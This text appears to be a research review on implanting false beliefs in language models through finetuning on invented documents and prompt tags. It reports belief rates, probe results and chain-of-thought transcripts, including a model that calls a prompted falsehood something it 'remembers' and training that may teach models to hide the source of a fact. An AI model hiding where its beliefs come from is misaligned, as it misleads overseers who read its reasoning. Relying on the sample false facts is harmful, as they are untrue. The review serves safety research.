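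Some finetuned models also used a false fact in one task and rejected it in another. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Elga and Rayo's witness, this model relied on different information in different tasks, so neither task alone shows what it believes.

### Recited, accepted or relied on

These tests help distinguish whether a model recites a fact when asked about it, accepts it as a premise in one context, or relies on it without prompting in a task about something else. A directly edited model that answers the edited question but can't reason from the answer is only reciting. The prompted models did more than recite, since they used the fact in other tasks. But they dropped it when asked what they really thought, so their behavior was close to accepting it as a premise in one context.

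Slocum and colleagues compared pretence with implanted belief by telling a model that had not been finetuned on a false fact to pretend the fact was true. The model gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when it was also told to examine its reasoning. They then tested situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle falsehoods and events before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer far less often than the finetuned one did. The finetuned models seem to have had no more accurate belief to use instead.

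Ordinary truth probes couldn't detect this difference. They classified most of the false facts as true in both prompted and finetuned models, although the prompted models often abandoned those facts when challenged. Such a probe may detect what a model accepts in a conversation rather than what it would believe outside it, as Schouten and colleagues' results also suggest.

A model may mention an implanted fact without prompting and still not rely on it. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the finetuned model how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from programmes that combine psychology and finance. It listed the Fibonacci claim as a cause of demand, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350. It didn't derive any of these figures from the claim,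 so the claim may not have affected its answer.

The judge model scored only whether each answer fitted the false fact better than the true one, so a high score can include answers that mention the false fact without using it. A recipe with the oven set to 450°F is better evidence that the model uses the fact, because the instruction depends on the false temperature.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

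Finetuning on documents requires a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in the tag before its document, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data.

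Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the chain of thought. On simple questions, the rate for the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rate before training was low partly because the model almost always cited the prompt when it acted on a fact. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

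In another test, a user asked the model whether a false fact was accurate, then twice told the model it was wrong. The original Qwen3-8B asserted the fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. The other 53% include conversations in which the trained model never asserted the fact, so it didn't change its answer in all of them. Models finetuned on documents about a single fact kept asserting it more often.

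The researchers chose a training setting that left the model's beliefs unchanged when the tag was absent. Its belief is therefore tied to a context, like acceptance, but its text often treats the fact as ordinary knowledge. The researchers also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten words the activations most strongly suggested. At the end of the tag, the average count for false facts was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained model, about the same as the trained model's count for true facts.

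This suggests that the trained model wasn't privately marking the fact as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have made the model less likely to register any falsehood in a prompt. The lens also couldn't predict which facts the trained model would keep defending.

### The implanted fact in the chain of thought

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, then told it to think critically about the reliability of its knowledge before answering questions about them. Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. The model switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10% of its chains of thought. These switches were usually towards the truth when the implanted fact was obviously false, and away from it when the implanted fact was plausible.

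A model can keep an implanted belief through this kind of reasoning without treating it as settled. In one chain of thought, the model noted that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, compared it with the implanted temperature of 450°F, and chose 450°F. The questions put to the model were also about the implanted fact itself, so the fact was often the model's conclusion rather than a premise.

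Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts show a fact used as a premise. In one, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. Qwen3-8B wrote that it remembered this, took the current year to be 2023, subtracted 1995 and got 28. A reader would correctly identify the false date as the premise. The answer depends on it, since Apple's real founding year, 1976, would have given 47.

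The same reader would be wrong about where the premise came from, because the model wrote "I remember" about a sentence in its prompt. The model also wrote that it should confirm the founding year, but it then repeated that Gates had founded the company in 1995 without comparing the date with anything. A reader deciding whether a model treated a proposition as settled should therefore look at what the model did to check it, not just at whether the model said it would.

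Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The model then withstood both rebuttals 55% of the time, up from 47%. But they warn that it may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. After such training, a reader can no longer treat the absence of "the provided facts say" as evidence that the model regards the fact as its own knowledge.

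A chain of thought can also show a model rejecting a fact that researchers implanted. *CRANE* (2026) describes this in reasoning models that take images as input. When an edited fact contradicted the image, the model cited visual evidence in its reasoning and rejected the fact, even though the edit was correctly stored. A test that only checked whether the edit was stored would have missed this rejection.

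Most of this evidence comes from judging the reasoning as the models wrote it. To find out whether a written premise affects the decision, researchers could apply the resampling method that Macar and colleagues used to a model with an implanted belief. In the kidney example, they would resample the trained model's reasoning until the tablet's supposed risk stayed out of the text, then see how often the model ordered the test. The belief would be acting mainly through the written premise if the rate fell to that of the untrained copy, and in some other way if the rate stayed high.

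### Are implanted beliefs like ordinary ones?

A model in these experiments might recognise the documents as fake and merely play along, but playing along seems to produce a different result from ordinary finetuning on documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the facts were true, it didn't believe them once the instruction was gone. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously artificial, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Labelling each document as false made little difference except for obvious falsehoods.

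Implanted beliefs also resemble ordinary ones in how they respond to new evidence. Finetuned models often gave up the false fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. Untrained models were about as easily persuaded of most of the false facts when the search results supported those facts.

However, implanted false facts differ internally from true ones. For the strictest probe test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true from false across many subjects. The probes detected most of the false facts, partly by using features associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained an unusually high number of words expressing surprise, so the probes may have detected the style of the training data rather than disbelief.

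Implanting one false fact can also make a model more likely to believe that unrelated, invented things are real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. The average was 34.3% in models finetuned on documents about a single false fact and 11.6% in the model trained to believe facts in the tag. A model that has become more credulous in general may use an implanted premise for reasons that have little to do with that particular belief.

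For studying chains of thought, the most important difference between implanted and ordinary beliefs may be how readily they come up. After a simple version of the finetuning, a model with a false belief about the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages and the marker reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them. Ordinary background beliefs usually go unmentioned, so experiments with implanted ones could exaggerate how often a model writes down what it relies on. Researchers could estimate this effect by implanting a true fact the model already knows and counting how much more often the fact then appears in its reasoning.
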